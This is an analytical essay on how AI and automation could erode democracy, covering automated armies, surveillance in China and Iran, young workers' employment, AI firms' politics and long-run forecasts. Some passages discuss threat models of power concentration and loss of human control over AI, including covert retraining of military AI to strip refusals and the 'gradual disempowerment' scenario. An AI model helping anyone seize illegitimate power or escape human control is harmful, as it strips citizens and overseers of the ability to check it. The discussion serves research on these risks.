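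Rulers have long looked for ways to suppress protests when their soldiers might refuse to. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him and sent the army in under other commanders. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy keeps most of the country's Shia majority out of its security forces and recruits Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan. In March 2011 it also brought in about 1,500 Saudi and Emirati troops and police, and crushed a large protest movement without serious defections. Automated forces could let any ruler suppress protests without relying on soldiers who might side with the protesters, as Bahrain's monarchy did by recruiting abroad.

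The online essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that such forces would still need people to maintain, supply and organize them, so a dictator would not command them alone. But most of those people would work far from the violence. A soldier facing a crowd can see whom he is about to shoot, while a technician updating a drone's software in another city may not know what it will do that night.

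Automation could also put the ruler in new danger, because whoever controls the software could turn the weapons on the ruler, much as the Ottoman sultans' elite infantry, the Janissaries, overthrew and killed Osman II in 1622. Von Knebel nevertheless expects automated armies to make coups against dictators less likely. Even if a ruler who feared betrayal divided control among several people, they would be a tiny group with privileges to protect, and they might have little sympathy for a crowd.

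The machines could also be built to refuse some orders. In its published principles for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A legislature could require something similar for military AI. The rule would be hard to enforce, because the government that buys the weapons could secretly have them retrained, and generals have good reasons not to want weapons that can refuse orders during a war.

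### Colonized peoples as a precedent

Carvalho thinks earlier waves of automation may be the wrong guide to the worst case, which he describes as unlikely but catastrophic. So far, the rich have depended on other people. A medieval lord could not grow his own food or run his estate alone, so he lived among stewards, clerks and blacksmiths and had obligations to them. In Carvalho's scenario, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food, build its houses and provide its entertainment. The family has no employees or customers, and because it buys and sells nothing, there are no transactions to tax.

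He also expects people to become less capable. A student who sees AI outperform most programmers has less reason to learn to program. Fewer skilled people then remain to teach others or serve as examples, which makes replacing the rest with AI more attractive. Carvalho considers the closest precedent to be colonialism's effect on many indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed religious and economic practices. Some communities lost skills they had relied on for thousands of years, and addiction and other social problems followed.

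The loss of skills is the most speculative part. Carvalho himself notes that human players of Go learned new strategies after a computer beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Chess is more popular than ever, although no human has been able to beat the best programs for about two decades. People may keep learning skills that bring them pleasure or status, but probably not skills like accounting that they learn mainly for work.

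Colonial history is also a poor guide to how a society treats its own members, because most colonized peoples faced foreign invaders and new diseases and had no vote in the state that ruled them. But colonizers wanted different things from different peoples. In the Congo, people suffered because colonizers needed their labor. King Leopold of Belgium's agents took hostages and killed people to force others to collect rubber. In the American state of Georgia, settlers wanted the Cherokee's land and had little use for their labor. The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and prosperous farms, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply in their territory. But the federal government forced them out in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died.

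The Cherokee are the more worrying precedent for people replaced by AI, because stronger groups wanted something valuable that the Cherokee held and needed nothing else from them. The biggest difference is that the Cherokee were not American citizens and could not vote.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and coauthors, argues more generally that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without human work, judgment and support. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could drift away from what people want, even if no AI system rebels and no dictator plans it. A company that replaces its managers with AI may earn more, and a government that uses AI to write its laws may act faster, so those that don't adopt AI risk falling behind.

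Carvalho's scenario ends with a small human elite in charge, but in Kulveit's even the rich might lose control. Power in one area could also weaken people in another. For example, companies run largely by AI could lobby for laws that make it harder for voters to restrain them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* treats this kind of slow handover as one way humanity might lose control of AI.

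### Votes, law and property without labor

One reply is that many people already have power without working. Retired people cannot strike, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 or over voted in 2024, compared with less than half of those aged 18 to 24. Britain froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020 but raised the state pension by at least 2.5% every year.

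Pensioners have even won concessions from an authoritarian government. In January 2005, Russia replaced free transport and medicines for pensioners with small cash payments. Thousands of them blocked roads and occupied squares, and the government raised pensions and restored some of the benefits. It could afford this because of its oil revenue.

But retired people keep ties to the workforce. They worked for decades, so others see their pensions as earned. Their children have jobs and votes, and most workers expect to retire themselves, so a cut in pensions threatens nearly everyone. People who had never worked would have weaker claims of this kind, although under full automation they would also be the great majority of voters.

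Property could protect people too. Shareholders receive dividends whether or not anyone needs their labor, and large investors want courts that enforce contracts. If the same courts protect small investors, a government cannot easily rob one group without alarming the other. For now, few people own enough property for it to protect them much, since the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

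Payments from the state are less secure than shares. Japan's samurai had lived for generations on stipends in return for military service. After the government introduced conscription in 1873, it no longer needed them as soldiers, and in 1876 it converted their stipends into bonds that paid most of them much less. Many samurai were trained fighters, but the new army defeated those who rebelled. A basic income would be similarly insecure if its recipients had no vote, because the government could reduce it by changing a single law.

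Holmes points out that data centers need land, electricity, water and the consent of local communities. This may give people a new kind of leverage, because they can refuse consent even if nobody wants to hire them. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building a data center in their area, and some communities have since voted on the question. However, the government can seize land, overrule local planning laws or use emergency powers over the electricity grid, and companies can look for another town or country.

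Native Alaskans succeeded in using this kind of leverage. In 1968 oil companies found North America's largest oil field on Alaska's northern coast and wanted to build a pipeline across land that Native groups claimed. The companies did not need many Native workers, but they could not get a secure route while the claims were unsettled. In 1971 Congress gave Native corporations 44 million acres and almost $1 billion. Unlike the Cherokee in the 1830s, Native Alaskans were citizens who could vote, and several sat in the state legislature. They also reached their settlement before construction began, when the companies still needed an agreement.

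## What AI in use has done to states, firms and workers so far

None of the rulers who relied on few workers or soldiers had AI. By the end of 2026, governments, companies and voters had several years' experience with it. They still depended on human labor, so the evidence comes from the early stages of automation, but some of it is directly relevant to the older explanations of why rulers share power.

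### The dictator's information problem

Rulers who frighten people into silence have a harder time finding out what those people think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, because repression can make a ruler less secure by hiding discontent. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, says this is why some authoritarian governments invite petitions or run opinion polls that only officials may read. A ruler without such information may not see an uprising coming, as in East Germany in 1989 and Tunisia in 2010.

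Silence can also help the ruler. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that under heavy repression the opposition, like the ruler, doesn't know how popular the ruler is. People who would join a large protest may stay at home because they can't tell how many others would come.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite shares power only when unrest threatens it. A ruler who could see discontent building would have time to arrest the organizers or buy off the angriest groups. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could give dictatorships this kind of knowledge, and that gathering all information in one place, which had been a handicap for them, might become an advantage. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that officials whose careers depend on good figures will falsify them, and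 that an AI system trained on false figures will repeat the errors. Democracies have faulty systems too, but critics there have more ways to expose the faults.

### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

The best evidence that AI strengthens a dictatorship comes from Chinese police departments. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched reports of unrest in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with about 28,000 contracts that public security agencies gave to facial-recognition companies, mostly in the 2010s. Agencies bought more of the technology after a quarter with more unrest. They might have been planning to buy it anyway, so the paper also examined unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can change how many people protest, but it gives the police no other reason to buy software. The link between unrest and purchases was stronger when the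 unrest depended on the weather.

Whether the technology then reduces unrest is harder to test, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore compared how different places reacted to weather that usually makes protests more likely. Let *A* be the amount of facial recognition that the local police had already bought, in standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is a common measure of how widely places differ). The estimated effect of such weather on unrest is about

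0.92 − 0.23*A*.

A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition cut the effect by a quarter. The reduction was at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest, so differences in how rich or well run prefectures were probably do not explain the result.

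This finding is early and fairly fragile. In the simplest comparison, the reduction is only just distinguishable from chance. Departments that bought more AI may also have improved their policing in other ways, and the records of unrest rely on news reports from a country that censors its press. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The change in police jobs is more relevant to the history of rulers who needed soldiers. A year after buying facial recognition technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The technology does little to reduce a ruler's need for obedient police during a protest, because software cannot disperse a crowd. But it lets a few officers find out afterward who was there, which once took many informers.

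The companies benefited too. Within two years of winning its first contract after local unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and many of them were for commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The government's demand for political control seems to have encouraged innovation in this industry, although dictatorships often discourage it because they can seize whatever an inventor builds.

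### Censored data and false alarms

The political scientist Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that repression spoils the data that AI needs. People who fear punishment avoid certain words and opinions, so a system trained on their posts has no examples of what they would write if they were angry enough to stop being careful. Yang obtained a Chinese social media company's model for scoring how politically sensitive posts are, and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the model censored less accurately where there had been more repression, and its accuracy fell most during crises, when a government has the greatest need for accurate censorship.

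By Farrell's account, adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a lot. The Chinese authorities can therefore improve their censorship by studying people outside their control. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Margaret Roberts, describes how, in the other direction, censored text from dictatorships influences AI systems that companies build in democracies.

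The Twitter result suggests the problem may not last. Yang first reported these tests in 2023. Large language models learn from text written all over the world, including a great deal by people who were not afraid, so they start with much of what the older model lacked. Carnegie Endowment (2026) still considers the data problem a serious limit, but also reports that WeChat, Weibo and the video app Douyin now use AI tools that can block posts before they spread.

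Better data would not stop false alarms. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that active opponents are so rare that even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. For example, if 100 people in a city of a million are real opponents of the regime, a system that wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,000 innocent people and at most 100 opponents.

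| Method | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check, 99% accurate | 99 | 9,999 |
| Two independent checks, each 99% accurate | 98 | 100 |
| One check, 99.99% accurate | 100 | 100 |

With a single check, only about one in a hundred of the people flagged is an opponent. The police can investigate everyone flagged, which is expensive and makes enemies, or raise the threshold for flagging and miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and say no amount of computing power will remove it.

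A second check removes most false alarms from AI surveillance, and AI could do that check quickly by analyzing a suspect's messages and movements, which used to take a human investigator days. The second check would help less if both systems had learned from the same censored data, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. A ruler may also not care about mistakes. In Xinjiang, the government combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs, and many researchers estimate that it detained about a million people. A government willing to detain people on that scale doesn't need to be accurate, though treating the majority of the population this way would be much riskier.

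Mistakes did matter in the rest of China during the pandemic. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the lockdowns, many holding up blank sheets of paper so that there would be nothing to censor. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December, under pressure from a strained economy as well as the protests. The protesters gained no share of power, and the government later detained some of them.

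Iran's government installed AI cameras to identify women who went out without a headscarf, but many women kept going out without one. In January 2026 protests spread to all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died. Bahrain's government also relied on some armed men from abroad in 2011. The cameras had not prevented the uprising in Iran, and the regime still needed armed men to suppress it.

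These cases suggest that AI has so far helped rulers identify people more than understand them. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* reports that surveillance has made it much harder for dissidents to organize anonymously. Arrests are easiest while dissidents are still organizing. Once a large crowd has formed, the outcome still depends on whether soldiers and police obey.

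### Young workers in the United States and France

If workers' bargaining power helped to produce democracy, one early sign of trouble would be employers needing fewer workers. There is little sign of this in total employment so far. The clearest changes are among people starting their careers.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, but the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI. It rose by about 10% in the other occupations. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers in the same occupations showed no similar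 gap.

Employers mostly reduced the number of young people they employed by hiring fewer of them, not by firing more. The losses were in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found much the same pattern. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But fewer people were leaving their jobs too, and companies that used AI intensively had about as many employees as one would otherwise expect. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports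 a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and argues that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate.

It is still hard to say how much of this AI caused. Employment in exposed occupations had already diverged from the rest during the pandemic. Exposed jobs also tend to require a degree, and something other than AI may have hurt the market for new graduates. In the American payroll data, young people's employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree, the difference falls to about 9 points and is barely distinguishable from chance. But this adjustment may hide a real effect, because AI may be replacing the knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national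 surveys.

Many companies have barely begun to change how they work. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed some 7,000 French firms and found that 67% of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI early in the year, but only 31% of the users had seen any gain in productivity. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. DG Trésor, the French treasury, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and AI use is still modest.

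For now, workers as a whole have probably lost little of their power to stop production. But the change may be harder to resist because it is happening through reduced hiring. When a factory closes, hundreds of people who know one another lose their jobs on the same day, often with a union to represent them. Graduates who never get a first job have no such group to join. If companies keep their older workers but don't replace them when they retire, a union could lose most of its members over 20 years without any mass layoff to protest against.

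### Who owns AI and who can use it

Boix expected ownership to become concentrated if AI stayed expensive, and dispersed if it became cheap. Both are happening, because the best models are expensive to train and run, but a fairly good one is cheap to use.

The leading AI companies have become very valuable. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Anyone can now buy shares in both companies, but stock ownership is concentrated.

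Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best models. The leading ones are Chinese, though the French company Mistral and Amazon have also released large ones. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon's Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on the company's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, Ergo's price per completed task was about an eighth of Claude's. Use is also spreading among smaller companies. In Genre and Parpais's survey, about 64% of French firms with 20 to 49 employees used generative AI, compared with more than 80% of the largest firms.

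A free model spreads the knowledge of how to do work, but it does not give everyone the same economic power, because the amount of work they can do with it depends on how many servers they have. If one server could do the work of ten people, a workshop with one server would have the equivalent of ten workers, while a company with a million servers would have the equivalent of ten million. If machines replaced labor, income would go mainly to the owners of chips, energy and land.

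Governments can also affect how far behind the open models are. In November 2026 the United States began to require licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centers entirely.

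Overall, use of AI is spreading while ownership of its most valuable parts is concentrating, though not yet in one company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely, and Amazon and Meta have the money to challenge them. This competition is better for a pluralist order than a monopoly would be.

### Votes on data centers and speeches in parliament

If Boix is right that elections correct economic shocks, voters should already be pushing politicians to act, and they are doing so on data centers. According to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), voters sided against data centers in almost all of the 41 local measures on the ballot in 10 states on November 3. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

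These votes show that ordinary people can still stop some of the world's most valuable companies from getting what they want. They did this without striking, which supports Holmes's idea that local consent can be a source of power. But the opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, not about who would receive the income from AI.

National politicians have paid less attention, and most of them want more AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to classify the speeches about AI and work, and checked its decisions against 728 human ones. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or automation in a relevant way rose from about 1.1% to 1.7%. By 2026 a third of those speeches also concerned work, so only about one speech in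 175 covered both.

| What speakers proposed | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Investment and help with adopting AI | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income | 2.3% |

Only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions. Roughly nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers. Radical-right parties, like conservatives and liberals, mostly described AI as an opportunity. But earlier research found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, so those voters may be getting little representation on this subject.

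In the models of power-sharing, the poor mainly want money from the rich, yet politicians hardly discuss compensation. One explanation is that few people have lost their jobs to AI, so politicians have no large group to compensate. If so, the correction may not have begun yet. A less hopeful explanation is that governments depend on investment and fear falling behind other countries, whatever voters want. This fits the finding that governing parties were keener on AI than opposition parties, even after the researchers allowed for ideology. If more people lost their jobs to AI, the way politicians responded would help to show which explanation is right.

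Money may also not be enough to satisfy voters. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) analyzes a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but a fifth of workers would stay even if offered 120% of their pay. People who valued work for its purpose, company or status became especially pessimistic about politics if they expected AI to harm their industry. An elite that offered generous payments in place of political power might satisfy many people but still face a large, resentful minority. The choice was hypothetical, though, and people who had lived on such an income for years might answer differently.

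### Have governments and AI firms formed an alliance?

China's government and its facial-recognition companies have something like the German alliance of iron and rye. The police get a tool for controlling protest, and the companies get contracts that they use to develop products to sell elsewhere. But the government is clearly the stronger partner. In late 2020 it stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company that Jack Ma founded, after he criticized its regulators.

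American politics offers evidence for and against such an alliance. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the next month the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

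Other parts of the American government have resisted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harms to users, especially children (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most state attorneys general are elected, so a popular lawsuit can help them win the next election.

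The companies also disagree with one another about regulation. A political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes strict state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. This is a little like nineteenth-century England, where landowners and manufacturers competed for public support. AI companies would find it harder to dominate politics while they fund opposing campaigns. But both campaigns depend on money from AI, and voters might reasonably want a campaign that is funded some other way.

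In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic acted like an official who refuses to carry out an order, but unlike General Xu in 1989, it could go to court. However, a government with several suppliers may turn to another when one refuses, so competition between AI companies protects people less well when the customer is the state.

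International promises on AI safety have so far been weak. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but the United States and China did not. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026).

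These dealings fit neither theory well. Local voters have blocked projects, and legislators and prosecutors have acted against the companies' wishes, so elections still have some effect. But hardly any of this activity concerns how people without wages would get an income or keep their influence. The federal government and the companies exchange contracts and favors, but they have not yet united against everyone else, and both could fail to persuade voters at the next election.

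### Why early effects may be a poor guide

Bargaining power may not decline in step with automation. Suppose a country's economy needs ten kinds of work, and the workers who do any one of them can halt all production. If machines take over nine, output may rise greatly, but the remaining workers can still halt it all and might win higher pay than ever. An economist studying the country at that point could conclude that AI had made workers stronger. Workers lose that power once machines can also do the tenth kind of work. Stable employment for experienced workers in 2026 is therefore consistent both with a lasting need for their work and with AI replacing them later.

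Regimes also change slowly. South Korea's economy boomed for many years before its dictatorship ended. The data on young workers cover less than four years, so even if AI were already weakening democracy through the job market, a change of regime this soon would be surprising.

The evidence on repression has a different gap, because all of it comes from cases in which people could have refused orders, even if they did not. The Chinese police hired fewer officers but did not stop hiring, and Iran's rulers relied on men who were willing to shoot. More data on facial recognition or censorship cannot show how a government would behave if its security forces could not refuse, or how its opponents would behave if they knew that.

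## Long-run forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Some forecasters have turned to much longer periods of history because four years of data on AI cannot show how regimes will change over the next century. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel looked at the five thousand years since the first states and concluded that democracy would probably decline.

### Garfinkel's argument

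Garfinkel counts a state as a democracy only if a large part of the population can vote and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally. For most of recorded history, he notes, almost no state met that standard. A few small Greek states came close for a couple of centuries, but they lost their democratic features as they expanded or as larger states took control of them. Modern democracy is only about two hundred years old, and most of its spread is more recent. According to Freedom House figures in Dissent's *Democracies*, 22 of the world's 80 states were democracies in 1950, with 31% of the world's population. About fifty years later, 120 of 192 states were democracies, with 58% of the population.

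Trends that have lasted two centuries often reverse. Witch-hunting spread quickly in Europe from the early sixteenth century, killed tens of thousands of people and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. But others last much longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, and Christianity and Islam are still widespread. Garfinkel concludes only that two hundred years is too short to justify much optimism.

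A rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 gives a rough idea of the odds. If all we know about something is that it has lasted *t* years, and we have no reason to think we are seeing it near its beginning or end, the chance that it will last at least *T* more years is

*t*/(*t* + *T*).

With *t* at 200, the rule gives democracy about a 17% chance of lasting another thousand years but an 80% chance of lasting another fifty. So it is possible to be pessimistic about democracy over the next millennium and still be optimistic about the next few decades. But age alone is a weak basis for a forecast. Industry is about as old as modern democracy, so the rule also gives it only a 17% chance of lasting another thousand years, which few people would accept.

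Garfinkel therefore also asks why democracy spread when it did. He borrows Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that elites share power when resisting would hurt them more than giving in, and argues that industrialization made resistance more damaging to elites and gave them less reason to fear democracy. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landlords did, because a large estate can be divided into small farms, while dividing up a car factory would ruin it. Factory owners also benefited from public schools. Crowds in cities and mass armies made ordinary people more dangerous to ignore, and unrest in one place could interrupt production along a whole supply chain.

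Automation would remove many of these conditions, including people's power to strike or refuse to fight. If most people lived on welfare and a few lived on investments, the rich would find it hard to argue that they had earned their wealth, and taking it from them would do less damage to production. Voters might demand much more redistribution, and the rich would gain nothing from educating them. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialization and full automation, and suggests that democracy may flourish only during this period.

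He also thinks automation could help democracy in some ways. Like Boix, he thinks the rich might mind redistribution less if they still had plenty left. Machines that counted votes and enforced the law could make democratic institutions hard to tamper with, although a dictator could use similar machines to make his rule permanent.

Garfinkel estimated the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than in 2021, assuming at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves. He first put the chance at 80%. After reading comments on the post, he lowered the figure to 65% and called it mostly made up.

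### Which history to compare with

Readers objected that Garfinkel had given examples of trends that reversed but had not counted how many did. Even if only 5% of a very large number of trends reversed, there would still be plenty of examples. Garfinkel agreed that a database of historical trends would be useful, but warned that historians may have overlooked many short-lived trends in the distant past. If so, the database would make trends look more durable than they are.

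A more basic objection is that the forecast depends on which societies one compares with today's. States have existed for less than 2% of our species' history. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that until about twelve thousand years ago, people lived in groups that had no strong rulers and made decisions together. On that view, dictatorship is the recent development. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki have since argued that many early foragers lived in larger and more unequal groups than researchers had thought, so this comparison is uncertain too.

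| Societies compared | What was usual | What this suggests about the future |
|---|---|---|
| All states in the past 5,000 years | Dictatorship | Democracy will decline |
| All human societies, including foragers | Possibly shared decisions without strong rulers | Dictatorship may be the exception |
| Rich industrial countries since 1950 | Democracy | Democracy will last |
| Societies that need no human labor | No examples | Nothing |

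Full automation would put every country in the last row. The rarity of democracy among farming states is therefore weak evidence about AI without an explanation of why it was rare. The comparison is relevant if rulers ignored people who had no bargaining power, but much less relevant if slow communication made it impractical to hold elections across a large country. Garfinkel's case thus depends mostly on his economic explanation, and he warns readers not to trust such explanations too much.

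Timing could also help democracy. One reader pointed out that people tend to keep the institutions they have, so democracy might survive for a while after its original causes had gone. If AI then changed human life so much that "democracy" no longer had a clear meaning, democracy might never have time to die out in the way Garfinkel describes.

### Von Knebel's review

Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion from research on why democracy spread and lasted. The first three explanations in the table concern why rulers shared power, and the last three concern why democracies survived and outperformed their rivals.

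| What helped democracy | Effect of AI that von Knebel expects |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and greater equality | More growth, but probably less equality |
| The need for soldiers and taxes | Little need for soldiers, though taxpayers may keep some influence |
| The value of educated workers | Less need for a large educated workforce |
| Economic performance and innovation | No clear advantage for democracies once AI does the innovating |
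| Success in war | Less value in having motivated soldiers |
| Better information and decisions | Dictators could process information centrally |

The evidence for the last three is mixed. Von Knebel cites research by Acemoglu and colleagues that found that income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democracies. One study of 132 countries found that autocracies were less innovative, but others found no link. If those other studies are right, democracies have no advantage in innovation for AI to take away.

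Democracies have won a large share of their wars, perhaps partly because they choose them more carefully. Opponents of a war can speak out, and leaders who lose one may lose office. Automated weapons would not remove these reasons for caution, as long as voters could still punish the leaders. Von Knebel thinks that of democracies' advantages, their better use of information is the most likely to disappear. So far, though, AI has helped dictators identify their opponents more than understand public opinion.

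Von Knebel considers two paths to dictatorship most plausible. On the economic path, inequality and weakened democracy reinforce each other, as Bell and Korinek describe, just as elites stop needing workers. Elites might still provide good public services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and von Knebel thinks such dictatorships could be the most stable of all because many people would support them. On the military path, automated weapons replace citizen soldiers and make it easier to crush a revolt. Cheap autonomous weapons could also spread to private groups, which might give rulers a new reason to keep the public content, but terrorists could get them just as easily.

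Von Knebel leaves out revolutions on the grounds that transitions in which elites cooperated have been more common and less likely to be reversed. But the line between reform and revolution is not that clear. The review mentions research describing democratization in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an attempt by elites to prevent unrest. This is hard to reconcile with its later conclusion that fear of revolt was probably not the driving force. If fear mattered more than von Knebel thinks, automated policing would be a greater danger to democracy, and the loss of jobs perhaps a smaller one.

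The review gives little attention to culture. It also sets aside a country's past experience of pluralism and whether its neighbors are democratic, partly because these are hard to change. That makes sense when looking for policies, but a forecast should include such conditions because, being hard to change, they may also survive automation. Danes, for example, grow up expecting elections and live among other democracies, and fully automating Denmark's factories would not immediately change either.

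### Optimists, pessimists and China

Confident forecasts about democracy have often reflected the mood of their time. In 1964 Philip Slater and Warren Bennis argued that continued technological change would make democracy universal if war disappeared. Twenty years later the French writer Jean-François Revel feared that democracy was "a brief parenthesis that is closing before our eyes". Von Knebel quotes that line as a warning about AI, but Revel was mainly worried about communism, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Optimism then returned and persisted after democracy had stopped spreading. The Igarapé Institute's *Is liberal democracy in retreat*, which used data up to 2015, suggested that a new wave of democratization might follow. By 2023, according to figures von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic.

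The best-known failed forecast concerns China. The economist Robert Barro had found that rising living standards tended to precede a gradual rise in democracy, and many people expected China to follow this pattern. In 1996 the economist Henry Rowen predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015.

Rowen was right about growth. China's income per person rose about fivefold between 1996 and 2015, and hundreds of millions of people moved to cities. But the Communist Party did not allow competitive national elections, and in 2018 it abolished the limit on presidential terms. Barro had noted that one could not tell from theory alone whether urbanization would help or hurt democracy, because cities make it easier both for people to meet and for rulers to watch them.

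How much this counts against the theory depends on how large an effect the theory predicted. Suppose that a typical dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming a democracy each year and that growth doubles it to 4%. A growing dictatorship would still have a 44% chance of lasting another twenty years. China is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that named a date, but only weak evidence against the claim that growth makes democracy more likely. Similarly, if AI doubled the yearly risk that a democracy would break down, most democracies might still survive for decades, and people could wrongly conclude that the warning had been false.

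### The internet as a liberation technology

In 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. The political scientist Larry Diamond argued more cautiously in his article *Liberation Technology* (2010) that the internet and mobile phones helped people report abuses, monitor elections and organize protests. For example, after a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, died in police custody in Guangzhou in 2003, an online outcry helped persuade the Chinese government to abolish the detention system under which the police had held him.

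Within months of the article's publication, protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used social media to spread news of their uprisings, and both countries' rulers fell. But Egypt's army, which had stood aside when the president resigned in 2011, took power in 2013. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns worldwide to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, compared with less than 34% after 2010. One of Chenoweth's explanations is that movements that use the internet to gather large crowds quickly may not have built the organization they need to negotiate or survive repression.

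Diamond described China's censorship and the Western companies that sold surveillance equipment. He expected a contest between governments and their critics, and he was optimistic that the critics would gain more. In 2019 he published an article warning of "postmodern totalitarianism".

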